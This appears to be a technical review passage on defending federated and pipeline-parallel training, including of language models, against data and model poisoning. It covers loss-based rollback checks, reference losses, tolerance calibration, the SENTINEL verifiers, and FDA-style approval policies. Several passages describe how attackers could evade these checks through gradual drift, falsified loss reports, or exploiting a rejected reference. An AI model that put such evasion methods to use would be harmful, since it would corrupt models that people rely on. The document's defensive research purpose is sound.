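The median of nine reports stays within the honest range as long as no more than four reporters lie. Dropping the highest and lowest reports protects against only one liar. The last row shows a drawback of using the median when clients' data differ. Three clients hold a type of data on which the model has become much worse, but the median doesn't reveal this. The server can't tell three honest clients with unusual data from three liars. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review, recommends filtering more cautiously when clients differ, and says that strong differences may require a trusted signal such as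 a validation set on the server.

Asking reviewers for rankings also limits the effect of lies, because a reviewer can rank an update last but cannot make it count as a thousand times worse. In Zheng and colleagues' method, reviewers rank the updates and estimate how many are poisoned. The server takes the median estimate and removes that many updates by majority vote. By default, a reviewer counts an update as poisoned if its loss exceeds the median loss by more than the median deviation. If the losses are spread evenly around the median, about a quarter of the updates exceed this threshold even when everyone is honest.

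A server might also detect false loss reports. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) flags a client whose reported losses suddenly depart from the usual trend. This worked against a client that started lying after an honest warm-up period, but one that lied consistently from the start might show no sudden change. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) tested an attack in which 40% of 200 clients sent reversed updates and under-reported their losses by up to one standard deviation. With under-reporting, the attackers kept their influence until about round 28, instead of round 22. That defence also had access to the direction of each update, which secure aggregation hides from the server.

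### SENTINEL and models split between workers

In all the systems described so far, each participant trains a copy of the whole model. Large language models may not fit on one participant's machine, so some projects use pipeline parallelism, which gives each worker a few of the model's layers. Workers pass intermediate results, called activations, forward through the layers and pass gradients back. A worker can corrupt either, and the damage spreads to honest workers further along.

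*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) places trusted verifiers between the layers. Each verifier keeps a running average of the signals passing through it and uses four measures of distance to compare each worker's output with that average. It sets the allowed distance based on the spread of recent normal values. A worker is banned after exceeding this limit five times, or immediately if it exceeds the limit a hundredfold.

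SENTINEL was tested on a language model with 0.6 billion parameters and 128 workers, with a quarter of the workers at each pipeline stage malicious. Without an attack, the final validation loss was 3.82. When attackers replaced their activations with zeros, the final loss was 11.76 without verification and 3.81 with it. SENTINEL missed every attacker that reversed its gradients or flipped some of their signs, but those attacks left the loss at no more than 3.99, about 4% above the loss without an attack.

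These results also show how much a whole-model check can miss. When attackers flipped the signs of 1% of their activations, the unprotected model ended with a loss of 4.67, 22% above the clean run. SENTINEL caught all of those attackers, but a whole-model check with a tolerance of 1.25 would have passed the model even with the clean run's loss as the reference, which a server would not have in practice.

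Without the comparison with past behaviour, when the researchers compared each worker only with the current average, just 23% of the flagged workers were malicious and the loss rose to 6.25. Performance on larger models was mixed. With 4 billion parameters and 176 workers, SENTINEL caught 69% of the attackers, and the loss was 3.71, close to the normal 3.67. With 1.2 billion parameters and attackers that sent outdated activations, most of the workers it flagged were honest. False alarms also increased when more than 60% of the attackers coordinated. SENTINEL needs an honest majority at every stage and a warm-up period with only honest workers, and it does not address backdoors.

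### How researchers test these defences

In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) reviewed 50 papers on defences for federated learning and found that many used easy tests. About 30% relied on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that is hard to poison. About half gave every client similar data, and about 40% used simple attacks such as random noise or reversed updates. Only 4% reported results for individual clients, although a model with a good average can still fail for some of them.

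The researchers then repeated some tests under harder conditions. With 20% of clients malicious, the trimmed mean lost less than 1% accuracy on MNIST but up to 50% on small colour photographs. On a set of clothing images, an attack reduced its accuracy to 80% when clients' data differed moderately and to 59% when they differed strongly. A stronger attack reduced it to 51%. Test conditions can also be unrealistically hard. In a simulation with about 300,000 clients, the same kind of attack had no effect even on plain averaging when less than 2% of clients were malicious.

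By these standards, FPP's use of clients with different data is a strength, but the noise and reversed updates it was tested against are among the attacks Khan and colleagues call naive. Fang and colleagues' results for loss-based rejection come from MNIST. SENTINEL was tested against attackers that knew its method and tried to imitate its running averages, and it caught all of them.

Testing a defence against a well-known attack is not enough either. Zheng and colleagues found that the min-max attack, a common benchmark, did little harm even to plain averaging once clients trained for several passes per round, because the poisoned updates were too small. Tests need attackers that adapt to the system they face. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) gave backdoor attackers full information about the defence, and attackers controlling between one and four of 20 clients defeated each defence used alone.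 Combinations of defences held against attackers controlling eight. A comparable test of a loss check would give the attacker the tolerance and the reference loss, and let it falsify its loss reports as well as its updates.

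## Choosing the loss to compare against

The server needs a reference to compare the new model's loss with. It could use the loss from the previous round, the loss of the last approved model, the lowest loss of any approved model so far, or a fixed baseline such as the loss of the initial model. Even with the same tolerance, different choices can lead to opposite decisions about the same model.

Suppose training started from a model with a loss of 1.20. The best approved model since then had a loss of 0.50, and the latest approved model has a loss of 0.60. An attacker then poisoned a round, and the server discarded the resulting model, which had a loss of 3.00. The table shows how a server with a tolerance of 1.25 would treat three possible results of the next round.

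| Reference | Reference loss | Limit | New loss 0.70 | New loss 1.40 | New loss 3.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous round | 3.00 | 3.75 | approve | approve | approve |
| Last approved model | 0.60 | 0.75 | approve | discard | discard |
| Best approved model | 0.50 | 0.625 | discard | discard | discard |
| Fixed baseline | 1.20 | 1.50 | approve | approve | discard |

### The previous round

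The FPP paper's text compares each loss with the previous round's, but its algorithm uses the last approved model's. The two are the same as long as the server approves every round. They differ only after a rejection, when an attacker is most likely to be active. Using the previous round's loss then has the same effect as the slip in the printed algorithm. The rejected loss becomes the reference, so a second poisoned round can pass. In this example, that round has a loss of 3.50 and would fail if compared with the last approved model.

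An attacker could exploit this. Loss usually has no maximum, so if a first attack pushed it to 100, the next round would pass with any loss up to 125.

One reading of Assumpcao and Villas's method avoids the problem. After a rollback, a new group of candidates measures the restored model's loss, and the server could treat that result, about 0.60, as the previous round's loss. But the restored model is the last approved model, so this amounts to comparing against the last approved model. It is simpler never to use a rejected loss as a reference.

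### How far approved rounds can drift

Comparing with the last approved model stops a sudden attack but not a gradual one. Each approved loss can be up to γ times the one before it, and it then becomes the new reference. After n approved rounds, the only guarantee is:

loss after n rounds ≤ γⁿ × starting loss

With γ at 1.25, the loss can grow by a factor of 9.3 over ten rounds. A six-class classifier with a loss of 0.60 could reach 1.83 after five rounds, slightly worse than giving every class the same probability. A tighter tolerance slows the drift but doesn't stop it. With γ at 1.02, the loss can still grow by a factor of 2.7 over fifty rounds.

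These are worst cases. Honest training lowers the loss, so the attacker has to take part often enough to undo that progress and add damage. It also has to stay just below a limit it may not know, though it can estimate the model's loss on its own data whenever the server sends it the model. FPP's reputation scores don't help here, because every approved round counts in the attacker's favour.

### Bio-creep in medical software

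Drift can happen without an attacker. In drug development, a company may only have to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. If each new drug is compared with the latest one that passed, small losses can add up, which statisticians call bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, asked whether the same would happen to diagnostic software that its manufacturer keeps updating. Until then, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved only algorithms that stayed unchanged, but it had just outlined a scheme for allowing updates that followed a plan agreed in advance.

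The researchers simulated software that sorts patients into sick and healthy. They judged it by its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update was acceptable if neither measure fell by more than five percentage points and at least one improved. New patient data arrived at each step, and a policy could approve an update only if there was statistical evidence that it was acceptable.

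Blind approved every update, and Fixed approved none. Baseline compared each update with the original model, and Reset compared it with the last approved model. Two other policies compared each update with every model approved so far and limited the rate of mistakes over time. The researchers ran each simulation 50 times.

One simulation was designed to cause bio-creep. Each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25 points, and the two measures switched places at each step. Each step was acceptable by itself, but every two steps lowered both measures by 1.25 points. In another simulation, the proposed models improved for 15 steps and then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives specificity and sensitivity, in that order.

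| Policy | Compares each update with | Gradual decline: final model | Ups and downs: average over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | nothing, keeps the original | 78.7%, 78.8% | 69.7%, 69.7% |
| Blind | nothing, approves everything | no better than guessing | 76.2%, 76.2% |
| Baseline | the original model | 77.8%, 77.9% | 76.5%, 76.6% |
| Reset | the last approved model | 71.9%, 71.5% | 79.0%, 79.1% |
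| Limit on bad approvals | all approved models | 78.1%, 77.8% | 78.6%, 78.7% |

Under Reset, both measures ended about seven points below the original model, although no single step was supposed to lower them by more than five. Reset approved about nine updates over 200 steps, while the policy that compared each update with all approved models approved about one.

The ranking changed when the proposals' performance went up and down. Reset had the best average, and Baseline did worse than every other policy that tested its updates. Baseline is safe only while the original model is close to the best available. Once the software has improved by ten points, Baseline can approve updates that lose nearly all of that gain. In this simulation it approved 42 of the 99 updates. A poisoning check with a fixed baseline has the same weakness, and it is worse if training starts from random parameters,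 because almost any model performs better than a random one.

Reset did well in that simulation, but FPP's loss check is more exposed to drift than Reset was. Sensitivity and specificity rose and fell together in the simulation, so a declining model was worse on both and failed Reset's requirement to improve on at least one. Reset is vulnerable when an update improves one measure at the expense of the other. FPP uses only one measure, the loss, and never requires it to improve, so it can approve a model that is plainly worse than the last.

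### Passing against every earlier model

The policies that prevented bio-creep count an approval as bad if the new model is unacceptable compared with any previously approved model. A proposed update is tested against every previously approved model, from oldest to newest, stopping at the first failure. A series of small declines can no longer add up to a large one, because the early models remain in the comparison.

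Another problem with repeated testing is that if a policy tests enough bad updates, some will pass by luck. Feng and colleagues therefore gave the policy in the last row of the table an error budget, which limits the expected number of bad approvals in any 15-step window to 0.2. Each new proposal uses part of the budget, which becomes available again when that proposal leaves the window. An even split would allow an error rate of roughly 0.013 per proposal, whereas Reset allowed 0.05 every time.

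The other error-controlled policy can also earn budget when a new model is demonstrably better than the previous benchmark. Ordinary approvals earn none, because a manufacturer could accumulate them by switching back and forth between two models that are each acceptable compared with the other. The two policies performed almost identically in both simulations above.

When the proposals went up and down, the stricter tests scored about 0.4 points lower than Reset on average. The gap was larger when every proposal was a large improvement, because a slow approval then delays a real gain. In that simulation, Reset averaged 77.0% on both main measures, and the policy with a limit on bad approvals averaged 75.3%. This seems a reasonable tradeoff for avoiding a seven-point decline, but it depends on how often bad updates arrive, which the researchers chose themselves.

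If the check uses only the loss, a model's loss is within 25% of every earlier approved loss if and only if it is within 25% of the lowest one. The server therefore needs to keep only the best approved model and its loss. One model may not be enough when the check uses several measures, because the highest sensitivity and the highest specificity may belong to different models.

### When the best loss was luck

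The lowest of many noisy measurements is usually below the true value. Suppose training has levelled off at a true loss of 0.60, and each round's measurement has a standard deviation of 0.03 because different clients report. After 50 rounds, the lowest measurement will be around 0.53, even though no model was better than the others. With a tolerance of 1.25, the limit is then about 0.67 instead of the 0.75 that the true loss would give, and honest rounds will usually still pass. With a tolerance of 1.05, the limit is about 0.56, and the server would discard roughly nine honest rounds in ten.

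A loss measured too low by chance can cause false rollbacks under either rule, but the last-approved rule replaces it at the next approved round, while the best-so-far rule keeps it indefinitely. The obvious remedy is to measure the best model again with other clients and average the results. In FPP, the server could correct e\* using the losses that candidates report on the restored model after a rollback.

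### When the data change

A loss can also rise because the world has changed. Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, followed two models that nobody updated. One predicted which intensive-care patients would die in hospital, and its loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over ten years of records. The other, trained only on data from January 2008, predicted the star ratings of Yelp reviews from their text, and its loss rose steadily from 0.85 to 1.15 by 2018.

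These are increases of 25% and 35% in models whose parameters never changed. With a tolerance of 1.25 and a reference loss measured at the start, the hospital model would be exactly at the limit and the Yelp model well beyond it. The true change in the hospital may have been larger, because the dates in the records had been shifted at random within a year to protect patients.

A rollback is the wrong response to a change in the clients' data, and it can halt training. For example, suppose the last approved model had a loss of 0.60 when the server saved it, but the data have since changed and the same model would now have a loss of 0.80. An honest round lowers the loss to 0.78. The server still rejects any model with a loss above 0.75, so it discards the better model, restores the worse one and penalises the clients that trained. The reference loss stays at 0.60, so the next round probably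 fails as well.

The server can avoid this by measuring both models on the same current data. The limit becomes 1.25 × 0.80 = 1.00, and the new model passes. Feng and colleagues' tests work like this, comparing the old and new models on the same patients. Using the same data also removes the noise from having different reporters in different rounds. Sending two models to every candidate doubles the download and the evaluation work, but the server could limit this to rounds that are about to fail. In FPP, it could postpone the final decision until the losses on the restored model arrive. Ideally the same candidates would measure both models. The disadvantage is that a dishonest client could also inflate the old model's loss to protect a poisoned new model.

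Even a comparison on current data can fail if the ranking of the models keeps changing. Feng and colleagues simulated updates that were worse on average but better at certain times. The policy that limited bad approvals averaged 68.7%, compared with 71.1% for never updating, because it approved updates when they were temporarily better.

Feng found no fixed policy that was best in every setting. Repeated statistical tests worked well when the data were stable but badly when the data shifted just after each approval. A more cautious method, designed for hostile changes, showed the opposite pattern. Feng's own method gives more weight to whichever policies have recently done well. It can also decline to make a prediction, for a fixed penalty, and refer the patient to a doctor, for example. This option makes the method safe, because it keeps the average loss below the penalty plus a chosen margin,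 under the study's assumptions about how fast the data can change. Feng concludes that without it, no policy is necessarily safe, including leaving the original model alone. In a training run, the nearest equivalent is to pause and have someone investigate when both the new model and the restored one do badly on current data.

### A limit per round and a limit in total

A server does not have to choose a single reference. It could approve a round only if the new loss e passes two tests:

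e ≤ γ × e_last

e ≤ Γ × e_best

Here e_last is the loss of the last approved model, e_best is the lowest approved loss, γ is the tolerance for one round and Γ is a cap on the total rise. Γ must be larger than γ, or the test against the last approved model never changes the result.

Suppose γ = 1.10, Γ = 1.25, and the last approved model has the best loss so far, 0.60. A sudden jump to 0.72 fails the first test, although it is below the cap of 0.75. An attacker that raises the loss by 10% per round gets to 0.66 and then 0.73, but the third step, to 0.80, exceeds the cap. Honest rounds can still fluctuate within the 25% range as long as no single round raises the loss by more than 10%.

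This design rests on reasoning and has not been tested. Feng and colleagues' simulations support keeping earlier models in the comparison, but they involved diagnostic software and did not include poisoned training. The cap also has the same problems as the best-so-far reference, so the server should measure the best model's loss again before acting on a breach and use the new value as e_best.

A breach of the cap needs a different response from a sudden jump. The damage may have built up over many rounds, so the latest approved checkpoint may already contain most of it. The server should therefore keep the best checkpoint as well as the latest one. Lowering only the reputations of the clients that trained in the final round would also be unfair, because they may have caused very little of the rise.

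The FDA's December 2024 guidance on planned changes to AI devices also recommends testing each modified device against both the original and the last modified version. In one example, a manufacturer retrains a patient monitor to reduce false alarms but must keep its sensitivity within a preset margin of the original device's. The current edition, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, dates from August 2025.

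*The Evaluator TFX Pipeline Component*, TensorFlow's documentation for a tool that checks models before release, gives an example in which a new model must score at least 0.5 and no more than a ten-billionth below the latest approved model. This practically rules out downward drift on the test data. But in federated training, where different clients report each round, the same rule would reject about half of all rounds once the model stopped improving.

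Any reference that can only become stricter will eventually need resetting, for instance after a lasting change in the data. If the server resets it automatically, an attacker may find a way to trigger the reset. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* describes how China's medical regulator, the NMPA, handles this issue for retrained software. The NMPA compares the software's performance with its performance at the last registration, and the manufacturer has to apply again if the difference is statistically significant. The reference stays fixed between registrations, however many small updates the manufacturer makes. Feng and colleagues likewise suggest a thorough review by human experts every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between, because their policies cannot limit errors indefinitely without becoming very slow to approve good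 updates. The equivalent for a training run would be to lower e_best automatically but require a person to approve any increase.

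## Setting the tolerance between missed attacks and false rollbacks

The tolerance is how far a new loss may rise above the reference loss before the server rolls back. Assumpcao and Villas allowed a rise of 25%. Tightening the tolerance reduces missed attacks, meaning poisoned rounds that the server approves, but causes more false rollbacks. How often each error happens depends largely on the noise in the measured losses.

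### Deriving the two error rates

Suppose the last approved model has a true loss of 0.60, averaged over a large population of clients, and individual clients' losses have a standard deviation of 0.30. If the server asks nine random clients to evaluate the model, the average of their reports has a standard deviation of 0.30 / √9 = 0.10, so the server will often measure 0.50 or 0.70 instead of 0.60.

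The reference is just as noisy if the server measured it with nine other clients. The server rolls back when the new loss e exceeds γ × e\*, or in other words when D = e − γ × e\* is above zero. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, D does too, with:

mean of D = true new loss − γ × true reference loss

standard deviation of D = (σ / √n) × √(1 + γ²)

Here σ is the spread between clients and n is the number of evaluators. The γ² appears because multiplying the reference by γ also multiplies its error.

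With γ at 1.25, a clean round that leaves the true loss at 0.60 gives D a mean of 0.60 − 0.75 = −0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.16, so D exceeds zero and the server discards the round 17% of the time. If an attack raises the true loss by 40%, to 0.84, the mean of D is 0.09 and the server catches the attack 71% of the time. With a perfectly accurate reference, the server would discard only 7% of clean rounds and catch 82% of attacks, so noise in the reference more than doubles the false rollbacks.

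The table repeats the calculation for other settings. The last column assumes that attackers poison 1% of rounds.

| Evaluators | Tolerance γ | Clean rounds discarded | Attacks caught | Share of rollbacks that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.10 | 34% | 89% | 3% |
| 9 | 1.25 | 17% | 71% | 4% |
| 9 | 1.50 | 5% | 37% | 7% |
| 100 | 1.10 | 9% | over 99.9% | 10% |
| 100 | 1.25 | 0.1% | 97% | 92% |
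| 100 | 1.50 | almost none | 13% | almost all |

With nine evaluators, no tolerance works well. If 100 of 10,000 rounds were poisoned, a server with a tolerance of 1.25 would catch 71 of them but also discard about 1,700 of the 9,900 clean rounds. Only 4% of its rollbacks would remove a poisoned round. With 100 evaluators and the same tolerance, that share would be 92%.

More evaluators don't help if the tolerance is larger than the attack. With the tolerance at 1.50, going from nine evaluators to 100 lowers the catch rate from 37% to 13%. A 40% rise is within a 50% tolerance, so the server caught it only because of noise.

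These figures are illustrative. Clients' losses are often skewed by a few very high values, which would make false rollbacks more common at loose tolerances than a normal distribution suggests. A small pool of clients would make them less common. In FPP's main experiments, the server drew nine evaluators from only twelve clients, so successive groups shared most of their members. With the same spread of 0.30, that overlap would cut the false rollback rate from 17% to about 4%.

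### Reducing the noise

By the same formulas, the server would need about 62 evaluators and a tolerance of about 1.23 to discard no more than 1% of clean rounds and miss no more than 5% of these attacks. Detecting an attack that causes half the rise would take roughly four times as many evaluators, because the noise shrinks only with the square root of n.

The server needs fewer evaluators if the same clients evaluate both models. A client with difficult data will report a high loss on both, and much of that effect cancels out when the server compares the two. If a client's two losses have correlation ρ, the square root in the formula becomes √(1 + γ² − 2γρ). With ρ at 0.9 and γ at 1.25, nine evaluators would discard 0.4% of clean rounds and catch 95% of attacks, which is nearly as good as 100 evaluators with separate groups. The correlation of 0.9 is a guess, but a server can calculate the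 real value from a few rounds of paired reports.

Measuring the reference again also prevents runs of false rollbacks. Suppose the server measures the approved model's loss as 0.40 instead of 0.60, which is two standard deviations too low. The limit is then 0.50, and an honest round fails 84% of the time. Each failure restores the same checkpoint with the same reference. When a round does pass, its measured loss must be 0.50 or less, so the next reference is probably too low as well. The 17% in the table applies to a freshly measured reference, and the rate would be higher over a long run in which the server never measures it again.

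The server could also reserve a larger group of evaluators for doubtful rounds. For example, it could use nine evaluators and a tolerance of 1.10 as a first check, then ask 100 other clients to measure both models whenever a round fails that check. With a tolerance of 1.25 in the second check, the server would catch about 86% of attacks and discard 0.03% of clean rounds. It would need the larger group in about a third of rounds. The first check should be strict because the second can correct its false alarms but can't catch attacks that the first one misses.

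Han, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Kick Bad Guys Out!*, use two stages for a similar reason. They argue that attacks on real systems are infrequent, so a defence that interferes in every round mostly lowers accuracy. Their server first compares the clients' models with earlier ones, and looks for outliers to remove only if that comparison seems suspicious. The comparison requires access to individual models, but the argument against interfering in every round applies equally to a loss check. *Zero-Trust Federated Learning for Connected Aftermarket Devices* (2026) describes a system for vehicle devices in which a suspicious update can get extra validation or human review before the server quarantines it.

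Waiting can also reduce false alarms. *FL-GUARD* (2024) looks for federated models that perform worse than the clients' own. Its server averages measurements over several rounds and reports a problem only after a set number of bad results. This makes sense when training is failing slowly. After a poisoned round, though, waiting means continuing to train a damaged model, so it's better to measure the same model again with new clients.

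### What each error costs

A false rollback wastes one round of training and adds some evaluations. In FPP it also lowers honest clients' reputations. A client's reputation declines in the long run if the server discards more than 53% of its rounds. With twelve clients and one persistent attacker, an honest client would lose about 55% of its rounds if the server discarded every round the client shared with the attacker and 17% of the client's other rounds. Its reputation would then fall until the server began to select the attacker less often.

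A missed attack makes the damaged model the new checkpoint and, in the example, raises the next limit from 0.75 to about 1.05. The harm might be small if a few honest rounds repair the model, but it could be very large if the damage persists or people use the model in the meantime.

The server can weigh the two errors by their expected cost per round:

cost = (1 − p) × α × F + p × β × M

Here p is the share of rounds that attackers poison, α is the false rollback rate, β is the share of attacks missed, F is the harm from a false rollback and M is the harm from a missed attack. The best tolerance minimizes the total harm.

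With nine evaluators and p at 1%, tightening the tolerance from 1.50 to 1.25 adds about 0.125 false rollbacks and prevents about 0.0034 missed attacks per round. The tighter setting is worthwhile only if a missed attack does more harm than about 36 false rollbacks. If honest training would repair the damage in five rounds, 1.50 is the better choice.

This calculation uses a single size of attack. The server would detect an attack that raised the loss from 0.60 to 3.00 at any tolerance in the table, so a loose tolerance mainly misses milder attacks, which usually do less harm. This is a good reason not to set γ very close to 1, provided the server also limits the total rise in loss over many rounds.

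Developers of large language models make a similar tradeoff. According to *K2-V2*, restarts waste computing time, but wide loss spikes sometimes hurt the model's performance on later tasks. Its monitor therefore restarts training only if the loss stays above one threshold for a whole window of steps and exceeds a second, higher threshold within that window. If the loss meets only a looser test, the monitor messages the engineers instead. *K2-Horizon* describes a spike that would not have been worth a rollback, in which the loss jumped from 0.89 to 1.07, about 15 times its usual fluctuation, for a single step and training continued unaffected.

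A rollback may also achieve little even when the alarm is justified. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), researchers skipped any batch of training data whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from a rolling 1,000-step window, and restored an earlier state of the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters). The instability came back later, and they suspect that skipping batches treats the symptom rather than the cause.

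### The same ratio early and late in training

A fixed ratio is usually too lenient early in training, when honest rounds lower the loss quickly. Suppose the reference loss is 1.80 and an honest round would lower it to 1.20. With γ at 1.25 the limit is 2.25, so an attacker can push the loss up to 88% above the honest value. An attack that raised the loss 40% above that value would produce 1.68, which would look like progress because it is still below the reference.

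The same ratio can become too strict later in training. If the true loss falls from 0.60 to 0.30 but the spread between clients stays at 0.30, the noise is twice as large relative to the loss. Nine evaluators with a tolerance of 1.25 would then discard 32% of clean rounds instead of 17%. If the spread also halved, the rate would stay at 17%. Whether the spread shrinks with the loss depends on the data, so the server has to measure the spread as training goes on.

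Differences between systems are even larger. In the example from *K2-Horizon*, 15 fluctuations amounted to 0.18, or about 0.012 each, so a 25% rise from 0.89 would be more than 18 fluctuations. With nine evaluators and a true loss of 0.60, a 25% rise is only 1.5 standard deviations of a single measurement.

The alternative is to set the limit in units of recent fluctuation. *K2-V2* and *K2-Horizon* use the following score to count spikes:

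z = (y − m) / (1.4826 × MAD)

Here y is the current loss and m is the median of recent losses. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance between recent losses and m. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the noise is normally distributed. A score above 5 counts as a spike. Both projects used this score to analyse their runs. The live monitors instead compared the loss with fixed thresholds, which the engineers had to choose for each range of losses.

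In a simplified example, five recent losses are 0.58, 0.59, 0.60, 0.61 and 0.63. Their median is 0.60 and their distances from it are 0.02, 0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.03, so the MAD is 0.01. A limit at a score of 5 corresponds to a loss of about 0.67. If the 0.63 had been a poisoned 3.00, the median, the MAD and this limit would be the same, but a limit of five standard deviations above the mean would jump to 6.45. Five values are too few in practice, but medians have the same advantage with more.

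Han and colleagues do use the mean and standard deviation, although they apply them to clients' models and not to losses. They remove a model if its distance from the previous combined model exceeds μ + λσ, where μ is the mean distance and σ the standard deviation. If honest distances follow a normal distribution, the chance of removing an honest client is at most:

e^(−λ²/2) / (λ × √(2π))

With λ at 3, this is about 0.15%. The bound is useful for choosing λ, but it ignores the attacker's effect on μ and σ. Among six values, the largest can be at most 2.04 standard deviations above the mean, because an extreme value also increases the standard deviation. A threshold of three standard deviations could therefore never remove any of six clients, not even the one that sent −6.50 in the earlier example. A single outlier can exceed that threshold only if there are at least eleven clients.

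Fluctuation-based limits need some adapting for federated learning. The K2 teams used a window of about 1% of the training run, which is thousands of steps for them but only three rounds in a 300-round federated run. A longer window gives a steadier estimate of the noise, but its median lags when the loss is falling quickly, which makes the limit too lenient again. The median also follows slow drift, so the cap on the total rise is still needed.

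A limit measured in fluctuations can also be too sensitive when the noise is very low, as the harmless 15-fluctuation spike shows. The server could instead roll back only if the score is above 5 and the rise is at least, say, 5%. The first condition makes it unlikely that the rise is due to chance, and the second ensures that the rise is large enough to matter.

### Who has to prove what

FPP compares two averages without allowing for their uncertainty. A server that does allow for it needs a rule for unclear evidence. The server can approve a model unless the reports show harm, or approve it only if they show that any harm is within the tolerance.

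A standard test at the 5% level gives a margin of 1.645 standard deviations of D, which is 0.26 with nine evaluators and γ at 1.25. A server that requires proof of harm discards a model only if D is above 0.26, while one that requires proof of harmlessness approves a model only if D is below −0.26. The table uses the same clean rounds and 40% attacks as before.

| Rule | 9 evaluators: clean rounds discarded | 9 evaluators: attacks caught | 100 evaluators: clean rounds discarded | 100 evaluators: attacks caught |
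|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard only if harm is shown | 0.5% | 14% | almost none | 59% |
| Ignore the uncertainty, as in FPP | 17% | 71% | 0.1% | 97% |
| Approve only if harmlessness is shown | 76% | 99% | 7% | over 99.9% |

If the server requires proof of harm before rolling back, noisy measurements protect the attacker, who would benefit from making honest clients drop out of the evaluation. If it instead requires proof of harmlessness before accepting a round, the noise stops training. With nine evaluators, the reports prove neither harm nor harmlessness in three quarters of clean rounds.

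The stricter standard makes more sense for a model that people are about to use, as in Feng and colleagues' tests for medical software. *Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recommends validating a new model at each participating site before a staged rollout, and returning to the last approved version if performance then drops. Requiring the same proof after every training round would take a lot of work, especially late in training, when most rounds change very little.

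A server could apply both standards for different purposes. It would roll back if the reports show harm, and save the new model as the approved checkpoint if they show harmlessness. If they show neither, it would continue training from the new model but keep the old checkpoint until more reports arrive. It would have to limit consecutive unclear rounds, since an attacker could otherwise do a little damage in each one. This design is untested, but it would avoid replacing a good checkpoint based on nine noisy reports.

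### The 4% rule and early stopping

Tolerances like γ are much older than federated learning. In *Accelerating The Convergence Of The Back-propagation Method*, Vogl and colleagues (1988) temporarily stopped using momentum after a training step failed to reduce the total error. Momentum carries the direction of earlier steps into the next one.

Neural Network Toolbox's *Variable Learning Rate (traingda, traingdx)* (2005), a manual page for MATLAB, describes a rule that closely resembles a rollback. After calculating new parameters, the program divides the new error by the old one. If the ratio exceeds a limit, typically 1.04, the program discards the new parameters and multiplies the learning rate by 0.7. Otherwise it keeps them, and if the error has fallen, it multiplies the learning rate by 1.05. MathWorks, which makes MATLAB, lists 1.04 as the default in its reference documentation.

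A 4% tolerance works there because the program measures both errors on the whole training set, so changing evaluators adds no noise and a measured 5% rise is real. The likely cause of such a rise is a learning rate that is too high, which the program can fix immediately. With nine random evaluators and the spread assumed above, the same tolerance would discard about 43% of clean rounds.

Early stopping uses a tolerance for a different purpose. A model that trains for too long can start to fit peculiarities of its training data, and its validation error then rises. Prechelt (1998), in *Early Stopping*, studied when to stop. One of his criteria measures how far the validation error has risen above its lowest value so far:

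GL = 100 × (current validation error / lowest validation error − 1)

Training stops when GL exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 5 is equivalent to a γ of 1.05 when the reference is the best model so far.

Prechelt compared 14 criteria on 1,296 training runs, covering 12 problems and 12 network designs. The table shows the four that use GL alone. Times and errors are relative to those at a threshold of 2%.

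| Allowed rise | Training time | Test error | Runs that found the lowest validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.82 | 1.010 | 68% |
| 2% | 1.00 | 1.000 | 72% |
| 3% | 1.45 | 0.994 | 75% |
| 5% | 2.01 | 0.991 | 77% |

In the last column, a run is successful if it matched the best result of any of the 14 criteria. Allowing a 5% rise instead of 1% took about two and a half times as long and lowered the test error by about 2%. Across all 14 criteria, Prechelt concluded that slower ones improved results by about 4% on average and took about four times as long. He recommended stopping early unless such small gains were worth the extra time.

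The experiment also shows that validation error often rises for harmless reasons. In one run, the error had 16 local minima before it began to rise for good at about epoch 400 (an epoch is one pass over the training data). The best model came at epoch 205, long after the first increases. A server that rolled back after every rise would have discarded many useful steps.

Prechelt's numbers don't transfer to poisoning, because a tolerance that is too loose has different consequences there. An early-stopping program keeps the best parameters it has seen, so a loose tolerance wastes time but doesn't harm the final model. In a poisoning check, a loose tolerance can let a damaged model replace a good one. Prechelt also used the same validation examples throughout each run, which makes tolerances of a few per cent practical.

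Another of his criteria divides GL by a measure of how fast the training error is changing. This allows larger rises while training is making rapid progress, which could help with the problem of early and late training. However, the measure is also high when the training error is unstable or rising, so an attacker could loosen the tolerance by destabilising training. A criterion that stops only after several increases in a row has the same drawback as waiting in *FL-GUARD*.

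### Calibrating the tolerance

The right tolerance depends on the noise, so the server should measure the check's error rates before relying on it. It can first run the check for a while without acting on the result, recording the ratio of the new loss to the reference in each round. The developers can then count how many rounds any given γ would have discarded. The clients should be trusted if possible, because an undetected attack in this period would make the tolerance too loose.

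Estimating the rate of false rollbacks takes many rounds. If four of 200 clean rounds exceed a tolerance, the measured rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 5%. If no round exceeds it, as a rule of thumb, the true rate is probably below 3 divided by the number of rounds. Assumpção and Villas's variant of FPP had no false alarms in three honest runs of 300 rounds each, which suggests a rate below about 0.3% in that simulation. The server can reduce the number of rounds needed by storing the individual loss reports of a large group on two successive models, then drawing many random sets of nine from them to see how often the check would fail.

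The log cannot show everything that would happen after a rollback. When the server doesn't roll back, each new loss becomes the next reference, so an unusually low reference lasts only one round. The developers should also test the complete procedure on trusted clients, with rollbacks turned on, before using it in a real run.

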